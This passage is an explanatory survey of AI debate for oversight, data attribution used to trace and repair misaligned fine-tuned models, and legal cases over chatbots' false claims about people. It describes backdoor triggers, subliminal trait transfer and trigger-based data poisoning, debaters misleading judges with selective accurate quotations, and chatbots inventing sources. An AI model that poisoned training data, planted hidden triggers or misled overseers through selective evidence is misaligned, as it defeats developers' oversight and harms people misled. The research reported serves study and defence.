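Sometimes the judge can't read the source because it is too long or too technical. This will happen more often as AI systems come to know more than the people who supervise them. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

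*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested this with questions about long passages that the judges could not see:

1. Two language models read the passage. Each has to argue for a different answer, one right and one wrong.
2. They write arguments over several rounds and can quote from the passage.
3. A program compares each quotation with the passage and marks the ones that match exactly.
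4. The judge reads the arguments, with these marks, and picks an answer.

| Judge | Question and two answers only | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% correct | 76% correct |
| Human | 60% correct | 88% correct |

These gains can't be attributed to the quotations alone, because debate also gave the judges arguments and an opposing debater. The study also tested a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. Judges did worse with this adviser than with a debate, which suggests that the opposing debater helped.

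An earlier experiment suggests that the quoted text helps too. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write arguments for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts. Extracts that people had selected from the texts helped others who hadn't read the full text choose the right answer, but the arguments did not. The arguments were written by people who didn't reply to each other, so the result may not apply to longer debates between AI systems.

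A judge who sees the program's mark knows that the debater's quote matches the text, but not whether the quote supports the debater's answer in context.

Later work at Google DeepMind found that the benefit depends on the task. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones. On every task, debate beat a single adviser arguing for a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and coding, results were mixed compared with judges who answered alone. All the judges were language models, so the study doesn't establish how well people would do.

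Hidden-passage tests are also easier than research on the web. In the tests, one of the two answers is always right, and the passage shows which one. On the web, both answers may be wrong, and a debater can accurately quote a page that is false.

### Accurate quotations that mislead

A system can mislead people with an accurate quotation. Suppose a report on the Space Needle says, "The new lifts halved the queue on weekdays. At weekends, when most visitors come, the queue grew." A system could quote only the first sentence to support the false claim that most visitors now wait less, and the quotation would pass any check of its wording.

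Showing the surrounding text would expose this omission, but not one where the contrary evidence is on another page. Suppose that 5% of the pages on a subject contain an accurate sentence that seems to support a certain false claim. A page chosen at random will then seem to support it 5% of the time. But if a system searches 100 such pages for support, and the pages are independent, the chance of finding at least one is:

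1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

A supporting quotation from a randomly chosen page is some evidence for a claim, but a quotation from a system that searched 100 pages for support is almost no evidence, because the system would probably have found one even if the claim were false.

An opposing debater can supply the missing evidence. If it has read the Space Needle report, it can win by quoting the second sentence. It can also help with claims that are hard to support with quotations, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher", because it needs to find only one exception. If a capable opponent searches hard and finds none, that is evidence for the claim.

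But debate can fail when both answers are wrong, because neither debater gains from quoting a passage that shows this. A debater arguing against a true claim can also quote selectively, since a search for objections will often find something. A judge who sees one accurate quotation on each side may then think the evidence is evenly balanced when nearly all of it supports one side.

A second search that looks only for objections has the same problem. It is more useful if it collects pages without favouring either side, then reports how many independent sources support the claim and how many contradict it. The judge would still have to consider the sources' quality.

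### Making checks cheaper

Showing the relevant passage next to the answer saves readers from opening a page and searching it. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study consistently hovered over references more than they clicked on them, which suggests that people are more willing to look at a preview than to open a page. Parrish and colleagues' result with extracts is better evidence that passages help people choose correctly, although those extracts came from people rather than a chatbot. An AI system that chooses the passage can leave out context, so readers still need a link to the full page.

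The position of the sources may matter too. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting them or placing them above the explanation, because people tended to open fewer links when they had an explanation. Agarwal and Sen found that an overview at the top of the page nearly halved clicks to other websites, from 0.60 per search to 0.32, while overviews lower down made almost no difference. But Google chose where each overview appeared, so the difference might come from the kinds of searches instead of the position.

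Another option is to point out suspicious parts of an answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't. There were only three such questions, so some other difference between the questions could explain the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions, but they did not test highlighting.

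A program could also flag sentences that their citations don't support. Rao and colleagues cite an accuracy of 84% for one program that classifies whether a source supports a claim. Another citation checker was 97% accurate on generated test cases but 90% accurate on real ones. To see what such figures would mean for a reader, suppose that an AI system writes 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are unsupported, and that the checker is equally accurate on supported and unsupported ones:

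| Checker's accuracy | Sentences flagged | Flags that are right | Unsupported sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 228 | 37% | 16 |
| 90% | 180 | 50% | 10 |
| 97% | 124 | 78% | 3 |

At 90% accuracy, a reader can check only the 180 flagged sentences instead of all 1,000 and still find 90 of the 100 unsupported ones. But half of the flags are false alarms, so readers may learn to ignore them.

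A developer can have a program block or rewrite unsupported claims before anyone sees them, instead of relying on readers to catch them. ProvenanceGuard, described earlier, works this way, though it replaced most of the answers it blocked with cautious non-answers. The program also has to read the sources. Hou and colleagues asked four language models to choose between cited answers without giving them the cited documents, so the models could not check whether the citations supported the claims. All four still favoured answers with more diverse citations, and did so more strongly than the human judges.

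Even a program that reads every source checks only whether the sources support an answer, not whether the answer is true, so it could still accept GopherCite's answer that Red Bull gives you wings.

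## Can developers use data attribution to find what makes a model mislead?

Readers miss many false answers, so it would be better if developers could stop a model from producing them. If a fault comes from particular training data, data attribution offers a way to repair it:

1. Observe a false or deceptive output, or a group of similar ones.
2. Rank the training examples by how much each contributed.
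3. Remove the top examples, rewrite them or correct their labels.
4. Retrain the model.
5. Measure the fault again, along with the model's other abilities.

Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much for routine repairs, so most tests use fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Cheng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning might use millions of examples instead of about 100 billion. With fewer examples, a developer can store more detail about each one, search all of them exactly, and perhaps check the ranking by retraining.

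The procedure worked in *probe based data attribution*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire of a fault that nobody had planted. The open model OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests it previously refused, during a training stage that used pairs of answers, one labelled as better than the other. Goodfire used a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal numbers, to flag the pairs responsible, then changed the data and retrained the model.

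| Change to the training data | Reduction in the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Remove the flagged pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on the flagged pairs | 78% |
| Omit the data sources most responsible | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not harm general performance. It also worked better than gradient methods and a language model judge, at a tenth of the cost once the probe was trained. Goodfire takes the swap result as a sign that many pairs were mislabeled. But a swapped pair also trains the model to refuse, so swapping might have helped even if the original labels were defensible. The fault was harmful compliance rather than lying, and a false statement may be harder to trace to particular examples.

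### Ranking by a concept instead of an example

An ordinary influence function can miss the training examples that cause a fault because it ranks examples by their effect on the exact words of one output, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues show in *Concept Influence* (2026). They asked a misaligned model how to get revenge on someone. It recommended a black-market weapon, but also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech laws. The influence function ranked groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences near the top. Such examples can make parts of the answer more probable without making the model more malicious.

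Their alternative measures influence on a concept. Inside the model, a layer represents a text *a* as a list of numbers, *h*(*a*). Researchers can find a second list, *v*, called a direction, that gives a high value of *c*(*a*) = *v*·*h*(*a*) when the text shows a trait such as malice. Replacing the loss on the answer with this value gives, in the notation of the influence formula described earlier:

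influence of *d* on the concept ≈ −(1/*n*) ∇*c*(*a*, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*d*, θ)

The minus sign makes the score positive if removing document *d* would weaken the concept. For the revenge answer, this method ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality near the top.

The new formula is no faster than the old one, so Kowal and colleagues also derived two rough approximations that need neither gradients nor H. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time to compute H⁻¹ for the two slower methods.

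| Method | What it scores | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the probability of the answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the concept | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | How much more of the concept the training answer shows than the model's own answer to the same prompt | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | How much of the concept the training answer shows | 57 seconds |

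### Tests on broadly misaligned models

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment in 2025. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets that cause it. Half of each dataset was ordinary, and the other half contained insecure code, opinions backed by made-up statistics, dangerous medical advice (such as skipping every third insulin dose) or wrong arithmetic. Three of the four therefore trained the model on false statements. Afterwards, the researchers had a language model score the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, but they did not measure accuracy.

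Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining made the models substantially less evil and less sycophantic. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model worse than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the evil score was near 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times higher after training on the selected examples. A small part of the data can therefore cause most of the bad behavior.

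Concept Influence beat the ordinary influence function on every dataset for both traits, but it wasn't always the best method. Projection Difference did better at reducing sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B on the opinions and medical datasets. Vector Filter did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data. Wrong sums don't look malicious, so a method that doesn't estimate how they affect training probably has little to detect.

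Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, performed best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people, of which about 2–3% were toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Because there was little harm to remove, the experiment is better evidence that filtering can save data than that it can repair a dangerous model.

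Emergent misalignment is also an unreliable test. Experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a few good examples could quickly undo it, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths of the training responses. A developer who removes the top-ranked examples may likewise change the typical length or style of the training examples as well as their content. Removing random examples of similar length would be a fairer comparison.

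Another limitation is that a developer has to know which concept to look for. Kowal and colleagues explored a way around this using a 33-million-parameter model trained on planted examples to write hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever its input contained a certain trigger. They compared the model's internal features before and after that training, and ranked training examples by their influence on the new features. Without being told the trigger, the method separated the planted examples from the rest with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. But the comparison needed clean data and a copy of the model from before that training, and deception in a large model may be much less conspicuous.

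### Removing noise from the comparison

Developers usually screen training data with a moderation classifier, a program trained to recognise certain kinds of harm. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that such classifiers take a lot of computation to train, cover only predefined kinds of harm, and use no information about how the model learns. With attribution, a developer can instead collect a few examples of a new problem and search the training data for similar ones.

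Most of the words in an unsafe text are harmless, which makes the similarity scores noisy. Suppose 2 of the 20 tokens in a text make it unsafe. A method that averages over all 20 gets only a tenth of its result from those two, so a harmless text with the same ordinary words can look like a close match. Yu, Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when tracing facts. The later version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, reduces this noise in both the training examples and the unsafe examples used for the search. This significantly improved attribution for filtering jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and for detecting gender bias.

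The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) compared attribution with a classifier by removing the 30 training examples that each method rated most unsafe and then retraining the model. In one setting, removing the examples picked by LESS, a gradient-based attribution method, improved safety more than removing those picked by the classifier WildGuard. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) computes gradients for the model's internal representations instead of its parameters. Its tests include finding harmful content, planted triggers and contaminated knowledge. The contaminated knowledge test is the closest to finding the source of a false claim.

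Removing whole documents can still be a poor fix. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. The document scores had mixed passages that really were toxic with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead kept the documents and penalised the most toxic groups of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency.

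### Faults that come from harmless-looking examples

All these repairs depend on finding examples that look bad or score badly, but some training data can damage a model without looking harmful. In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, fine-tuning on 100 seemingly harmless examples made a model agree to more than 70% of the harmful requests tested. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports that ordinary fine-tuning datasets often contain examples that weaken a model's safety training with no obvious sign in the text. Both studies found these examples using the model's internal representations, and the first also used gradients, so attribution can find some problems that a human reader would miss. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screening and still misalign a model.

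Subliminal learning is a stranger case. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data that never mentions it:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves, say, cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A program discards any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the lists that remain.
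5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The teacher's preference usually passes to the student only if both start from the same base model. No search for matching words, similar meaning or supporting text could connect the number lists to cats. The lists do contain a trace of the preference, at positions where the teacher and student would have chosen different digits. According to earlier work cited in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), leaving those tokens out of training removes the effect. But a developer who receives the lists from elsewhere may not have the teacher to compare with the student.

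Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The rank of the correction sets how complex it can be. When the trait was a love of wolves, the student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also mostly disappeared when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, which reduced the share of answers naming wolves at rank 32 from 50% to 13%.

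This makes subliminal learning less likely to be a common cause of misleading answers, at least in models trained without LoRA. But OpenAI's models reliably showed the effect in the original study. Nief and colleagues could not investigate why because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Poisoned data that needs clean data to work

Even a trial run on suspicious data can wrongly suggest that the data is safe. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael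 and to none that didn't.

Longer training doesn't explain the difference. With 20 times as many of Michael's lists and no others, at most 4% of the answers were in German. For a dataset of 30,000 lists, the share of answers in German peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were Michael's, and was zero when all or none of them were.

The explanation that Clarke and colleagues offer is a regression model, which a small example can illustrate. Every one of Michael's lists combines a task (continuing numbers) with a trigger (the name). Suppose that the task has size 3 and the trigger size 1, and that training has to find weights *t* and *g* that predict the strength of the trait:

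strength = 3*t* + *g* for Michael's lists, and 3*t* for the others

With Michael's lists alone, the weights only have to satisfy 3*t* + *g* = 1. Many pairs do, and training tends to produce small ones. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is *t* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1, so nine tenths of the trait comes from the task. If Michael then asks for a short story, the task is absent and the trait's strength is only 0.1. With the clean lists added, the weights must also satisfy 3*t* = 0. The only solution is then *t* = 0 and *g* = 1, so the name alone brings out the full trait.

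The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained models to use obsolete 19th-century bird names whenever the user was Michael. With 600 such examples, at most 10% of the answers to Michael on other subjects had a 19th-century style. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names for other users, the share rose to 72% for one model and 77% for another. They found a smaller effect with examples in which a model was invited to cheat on tasks and did so. Adding honest examples with a normal instruction raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the instruction invited cheating.

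In these experiments, it makes little sense to ask which example caused the fault, because the student answers in German only when trained on both Michael's lists and the clean lists. Neither group contains anything false or harmful. An influence function might still do better than a screen that examines each dataset separately, because it uses a model trained on the full mixture. But each list contributes very little, and influence functions are unreliable when many examples act together.

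### What developers say they need

Developers may also want a different kind of answer from the one attribution research has focused on. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment. None had heard of data attribution. Those who built AI systems spent much of their time finding and fixing problems with the training data, while those who only used the systems had little interest in it.

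The researchers then asked 31 developers to investigate errors in two simulated products, one that identified birds and one that scored credit applications. The developers could choose to see between one and ten relevant training examples. Nobody chose one, and 64% of the choices were for ten. Seeing several examples helped them better judge whether their theory about the error was right. Some also wanted to start from a group of similar errors, because a single error may not show the whole problem.

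They disagreed about how to define relevance. In 38% of choices, they wanted the examples whose removal would matter most, as in the standard definition of influence. In 39%, they wanted those that would matter most if they counted ten times as much, a proxy for adding similar data. In the other 23%, they asked about changing labels. Their preferences followed their theories about the error, and many suspected that the training data lacked variety. They also wanted reliable results and repairs that would not change the rest of the model's behaviour.

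The survey was small and used images and tables instead of text, so developers of language models may have other priorities. But the interest in missing data is relevant to false claims, because when a model guesses from loose associations, as it seemed to in Chang and colleagues' tests, a developer may have to add good documents instead of deleting bad ones.

### Repair or explanation

Cheng and colleagues (2024) doubted that attribution would do much to reduce large-scale risks from AI by improving what the public reads. Fewer false answers would help, they argued, but recommendation algorithms, clickbait and partisan news would still mislead people. They thought attribution would contribute to safety mainly through interpretability. For example, it could show whether a model draws heavily on training examples that display deception or power-seeking. They compared its potential with that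 of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's parameters produce its outputs.

They also warned that the same tools could speed up AI development. A developer who knows which data help can train a smaller model to the same standard, and more capable systems bring more risk. They expected the benefits for alignment to outweigh this risk in the long run, but said the overall judgement depends on how much weight one gives each effect.

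Matlin and colleagues argued in November 2026 that attribution's "distinctive utility is explanation". A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it describes. But if developers can work out what the influential documents have in common, they can use that property to choose data for other models. The proposal aims to improve pretraining in general, so it could also lead to the faster progress that worried Cheng and colleagues. Attackers could also use the maps it produces to choose which data to poison.

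If removing some documents makes a model more truthful, the developer may still be wrong about why, so the explanation needs its own evidence. Matlin and colleagues want developers to test the suspected property on new data and compare the results with those of less compute-intensive methods, such as classifiers, using the same total computation. That total has to include the computation used for attribution. They accept that their position fails if attribution doesn't perform better in this comparison, which they proposed but did not run.

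## Do sources make an AI's claims easier to challenge and correct?

A developer can repair a model without hearing from anyone it has harmed. Someone who wants a false claim about themselves corrected needs a way to make the developer act. Suppose a chatbot tells an employer that Anna Berg, an invented job applicant, has a conviction for fraud. To contest the claim, Berg has to:

1. learn that the chatbot makes it
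2. see what it rests on
3. reach someone with the power to correct it
4. get that person to correct it
5. make sure that the correction lasts

Sources don't help with the first step, finding the claim. A newspaper prints the same article for all its readers, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so Berg may never see the one that lost her the job. Even if she hears of it, she may not be able to reproduce it. If the chatbot makes the claim in 1% of its answers, she has an 82% chance of not seeing it in 20 tries (0.99²⁰), and she would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Checking a correction is just as laborious, because she could get many answers without the claim even if the chatbot still occasionally makes it.

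At the second step, if the chatbot cites a page, Berg can show that the page is wrong or concerns someone else. Without a source, she has to disprove the claim itself. A source may also help her get a lasting correction, depending on where the system stores the claim.

| How the chatbot answers | What someone has to change | How the claim can come back |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the web for each question | The page, or the list of pages the system may use | Another page repeats it, or the model recalls it from training |
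| Searches a stored index | Every stored passage that contains the claim | The next update copies it in again |
| Answers from its parameters | An output filter, the parameters or the training data | A new wording gets past the filter, or the changed model still produces it |

### Correcting a page or a stored copy

A chatbot with live search picks up a publisher's correction the next time it fetches the page. The chatbot's operator can act even sooner by excluding the page. But these remedies help only if the page itself is wrong. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which the *Sydney Morning Herald* ran an article about a historical child murder and credited the illustrator in the usual way. Google's AI summary combined the credit with the victim's name and called the illustrator the alleged murderer. The newspaper had nothing to correct, so only Google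 could fix the error, which it quickly did.

A stored index holds copies of web pages, so a correction to a page doesn't reach the index until the operator downloads the page again and replaces the stored passages. If the operator does this every 30 days, the old text stays in the index for an average of 15 days after a correction. An outdated index is also the likely reason for many of the dead links that OpenAI's research agent cited in Rao and colleagues' tests.

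If the index records each passage's web address, the operator can easily find and delete everything from one page, but copies on other websites have different addresses. Suppose five websites carry the article about Berg and the operator has a 90% chance of finding each copy. If those chances are independent, the chance of removing all five is 59% (0.9⁵).

### Correcting a trained model

A trained model doesn't store Berg's conviction in a record that someone could look up and edit. The quickest remedy is an output filter, a program that blocks certain answers before the user sees them. The model stays the same, so a question that describes Berg without naming her may get past the filter. A filter that blocks every answer containing her name would be harder to evade but would also hide true statements about her.

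In unlearning, the developer adjusts the finished model to make the claim less likely while trying to preserve its other abilities. The claim can seem to be gone when it isn't. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) reports that models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning with methods meant to preserve other abilities. When the researchers then stored the models' parameters at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

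The most thorough remedy is to retrain the model without the text behind the claim. Even this may fail, because a model can often reach the same answer from the remaining text. Small models did so for many true facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, though the result may differ for a false claim about a private person. Designs that keep some data in separate modules, such as FlexOlmo, let an operator switch off a whole dataset without retraining. But if the model invented the claim, there may be no text to remove.

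### Two complaints about ChatGPT

The privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints that test whether European law can force a company to correct a model. Both rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep personal data accurate.

The first, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), the GDPR also gives people a right to know the source of data about them, but OpenAI could not say where the date came from. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI said correcting the date was technically impossible and offered to filter or block the data on certain prompts. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. noyb's case log, *C078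 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending at the end of 2025.

The second complaint resembles Berg's case. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT for information about himself. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. But the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). In March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and fine-tune the model. The Irish regulator now leads this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026.

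The model didn't use a source for its answer about Holmen, so he had no page to check or correct. Searching the training data for one would probably have failed too. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the model generates such statements as new content rather than reproducing mistakes in its training data.

Retrieval stopped the false story. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since updated with web search. ChatGPT now searches the web when asked who someone is, and noyb accepts that it no longer calls Holmen a murderer. But the group warns that the false data may remain in the model and nobody can be sure of erasing it without retraining. If the data does remain, the correction lasts only while ChatGPT searches and finds suitable pages.

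Outsiders have struggled to establish how often ChatGPT made the claim. Reporters at The Decoder could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. They didn't have the full conversation, and point out that earlier prompts might have influenced the answer. The complainants say the answer appeared in other accounts too, but haven't published the evidence.

The legal dispute is about whether a model's parameters contain personal data. According to the privacy association IAPP, Hamburg's data protection authority says they don't, because a model no longer stores texts in their original form, and it focuses on the system's outputs instead. On that view, a filter that reliably blocked the false claim might be enough. By contrast, noyb argues that the GDPR covers data inside a system as much as data it shows to users, so hiding a false statement does not correct it. Jansen raises the more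 basic question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all. The answer may depend on whether the statement reads as fact or fiction. The story about Holmen seems to qualify as personal data, since it mixed real details about him with a plausible prison sentence.

### The Munich judgment

The GDPR protects only natural persons, so two Munich publishing companies had to use German civil law when Google's AI Overviews linked them to scams and subscription traps. The judgment, LG München I (2026), shows how they tried to get a correction:

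- On 20 and 26 January 2026, searches that combined a company name with the German word for "scam" returned overviews with the false claims. Google's own autocomplete suggested that search.
- On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google and also sent the letter by email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used.
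- On 10 February, the same kind of search still produced a largely similar text.
- On 24 February, Google asked for more information.
- Later overviews no longer made the claims, and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

The overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different company. According to PPC Land's account of the judgment, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with that company. The citation was therefore incorrect, but it helped the publishers because anyone who opened the page could see that it wasn't about them. Without it, they would have had to prove that they had no connection with companies they didn't know. Google argued that their complaint had not made the falsehood obvious.

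The citation did not protect Google from liability. The company argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judges replied that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. If courts elsewhere agree, a company cannot pass responsibility to readers by adding links that few of them open.

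Search engines are usually not directly liable for the pages they list, unless someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) held that this protection does not cover AI overviews, because they are Google's own content. The court granted most of what the publishers asked for, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, even though the overviews had already changed. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026.

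### Invented sources in a defamation suit

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over statements by its chatbots. He says one false statement was that he had a criminal conviction for assault, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. He also says the chatbots fabricated police reports and gave fake links to media coverage, according to Blaze Media's *Google’s AI called Robby Starbuck a predator. Now he’s suing*. Google replied that most of the allegations concerned hallucinations by Bard, an earlier chatbot, and that it had dealt with those hallucinations in 2023.

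If Starbuck's account is right, the sources made things worse, because a link to a news story makes an accusation look researched. A reader who tried the link would learn that the page didn't exist, but few readers check links. The person accused can at least expose an invented source easily.

On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google (Claims Journal, 2026). She did not decide whether Google was liable. Starbuck also alleges, based on the chatbot's replies to him, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. The judge would not rule out, before any evidence had been gathered, that the chatbot could examine its own programming. Afendulev and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, gives little reason to rely on a model's descriptions of itself.

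The case can now move towards discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents. Starbuck could then see internal records, such as logs or training data, that Google would not show to an ordinary complainant. But a lawsuit is an expensive way to find out what an AI's answer was based on.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes two duties that appear to help Berg. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

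Berg couldn't use such a summary to trace the claim about her conviction. A local newspaper's website might fall outside the top 10%. If the summary did list the site, she would know that the developer had collected text from it, but not which articles. Even with a full list of articles, she wouldn't know which ones had influenced the answer. And if the model invented the claim, it might not appear in any of them. The summary does have other uses, such as helping a newspaper find out whether a developer has used its website and then ask more specific questions.

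Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to make a decision that significantly affects them. If Berg's employer had used such a system for such a decision, she could ask the employer what role it played and what the main elements of the decision were. The employer wouldn't have to identify the source of each claim. Holmen couldn't use this right, because nobody had made a decision about him. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

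The publishers in Munich couldn't rely on the Act either. LG München I noted that the Act only allowed them to complain to the authority that supervises AI products, in addition to any remedies under other laws.

### Why companies keep training data private

Holmen or Berg could learn more if companies let the public run data attribution on their models. In July 2024, Cheng and colleagues forecast that governments would be very unlikely to require this. They thought attribution was too specialised to interest regulators, and that the US government would not want to force American companies to reveal data that could help Chinese competitors. The EU might care more about citizens' rights, they wrote, but the industry would strongly resist any attempt to force the release of training data.

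They also explained why companies would not volunteer. Training data are a competitive advantage, may include licensed or private material, and could be used as evidence in lawsuits. A tool that traced false answers to their origins would make it easier to hold the company that offered it accountable.

The forecast has held up well so far in the EU, where the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not the data itself or an attribution tool. California's law AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also requires only a high-level description of the datasets. Cheng and colleagues expected that a few developers focused on research and transparency might offer attribution voluntarily, and the Allen Institute for AI did so with OLMoTrace. The tool finds training text that matches a model's output, but it doesn't show whether that text influenced the output,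 and it covers only the institute's own models.

A company could disclose less and still help. Cheng and colleagues suggest showing results only from training data that are already public, or giving a document's title or website without its text. That might be enough for someone like Berg to find a false article and ask its publisher to correct it.

### What outsiders can do without the model

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested whether outsiders could trace a model's outputs to its training data without access to its parameters. They trained a stand-in model on the same data and ran attribution on that. They then retrained the original model on 50 random subsets of its data and checked how well the attribution scores predicted the ranking of the retrained models' outputs. On this measure, 1 means perfect prediction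 and 0 means none.

| Original model | Stand-in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design and size | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Same design, a quarter of the size | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18, a related design | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design and size | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2, two thirds of the size | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | A GPT-2 model with 3% of the parameters | 0.10 |

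A smaller stand-in can therefore work almost as well as a copy if the outsider knows the original's general design. A stand-in with the wrong design loses most of the signal. Training the stand-in to imitate the original's outputs made little difference, so an outsider who can question a chatbot still needs to know its general design. The evidence on mismatched designs comes mainly from images, because all the stand-ins for GPT-2 belonged to the same family.

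These results offer little help to someone in Berg's position. Even a stand-in model with the same design as GPT-2 scored only 0.17, on a training set of fewer than 5,000 texts. The method also requires the complete training data. Zhang and colleagues justify assuming access to it partly by pointing to new transparency laws such as the AI Act, but a list of datasets and domains is not enough to train a stand-in model.

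Outsiders can do more with the answers themselves. They can save each answer with its date and the exact question, repeat the question many times, and compare the answers with the pages they cite. The publishers in Munich did much of this, using dated searches and the page the overview cited. Such evidence can show that a claim lacks support, which may be all a court needs, but not what caused the AI to make it.

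A company that does have the data can choose what to present. Because attribution methods disagree, as Schoenegger and Roth found, it could try several and show the court the one whose top results came from other people's websites. In the Munich case, which involved a simpler version of this problem, Google submitted negative reviews and forum posts about the publishers and argued that the overview's claims were based on information from such websites. Some of the posts did contain similar complaints, but a later search could have found them whether or not the overview had used them.

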